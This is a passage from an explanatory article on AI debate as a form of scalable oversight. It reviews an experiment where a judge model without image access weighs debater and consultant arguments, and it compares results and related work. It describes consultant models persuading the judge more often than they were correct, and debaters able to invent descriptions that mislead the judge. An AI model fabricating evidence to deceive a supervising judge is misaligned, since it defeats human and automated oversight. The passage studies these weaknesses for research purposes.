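The judge, which saw no pictures, was right about 59% of the time in debates. If it had picked one of the two answers at random, it would have been right about 42% of the time, the average of the first column. Consultants convinced the judge much more often than they were right, except for Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate of the four. In debates, a model's share of wins was roughly in line with its accuracy.

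The experiment gives the clearest evidence on two of the omissions, since the players argued in words and chose their own sides. Its evidence about the opponent is weaker. A debate judge received two descriptions of the picture and two candidate answers, while a consultancy judge received one of each, so part of the gain may come from a second source of information. The advantage over consultancy also shrank from 12.8 points for the weakest model to 0.6 for the strongest, as a good consultant left little for an opponent to correct.

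Like the 2018 game, the experiment uses a gap in knowledge to stand in for a gap in ability. Each debater had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the judge had 32 billion and had learned from a model built for reasoning. The judge couldn't see, but it was probably better at weighing an argument than the debaters it supervised.

Adhikari and Lapata also fine-tuned two models on the judge's written reasoning, without using the correct answers, and tested each on a collection of questions left out of its training. LLaVA-1.5, which hadn't taken part in the debates, improved from an average of 45.3% to 52.1% with reasoning from debates, but fell to 43.4% with reasoning from consultancies. LLaVA-OneVision improved from 63.2% to 67.5% with debates and to 65.0% with consultancies. The models were trained to answer questions, like the classifier in the 2019 replication,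 rather than to win debates, so the experiment doesn't show whether training to win would make them more misleading.

Other image "debates" are collaborations and address none of these omissions. In *WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025), some models proposed solutions while others checked and weighted them, which raised accuracy by 2–7% over earlier methods of combining models. *Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026) instructs the judge to read the image itself and treat the debate only as supporting evidence, so it doesn't test whether debaters could mislead a judge that can't see the image.

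The pixel game worked because debaters couldn't invent the pixels they revealed. Adhikari and Lapata's design also gave up this rule, so debaters could invent any of the evidence the judge received. Comparing a debater's points with its own description catches contradictions but misses a false description that is consistent. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledged that an eloquent model could lead the judge to a wrong answer by describing things that aren't in the picture. Earlier text debates had a partial safeguard, since debaters could show the judge quotes from the hidden text. For pictures, Adhikari and Lapata suggested that future judges might see part of the image, so that a debater could support a disputed claim with real pixels.
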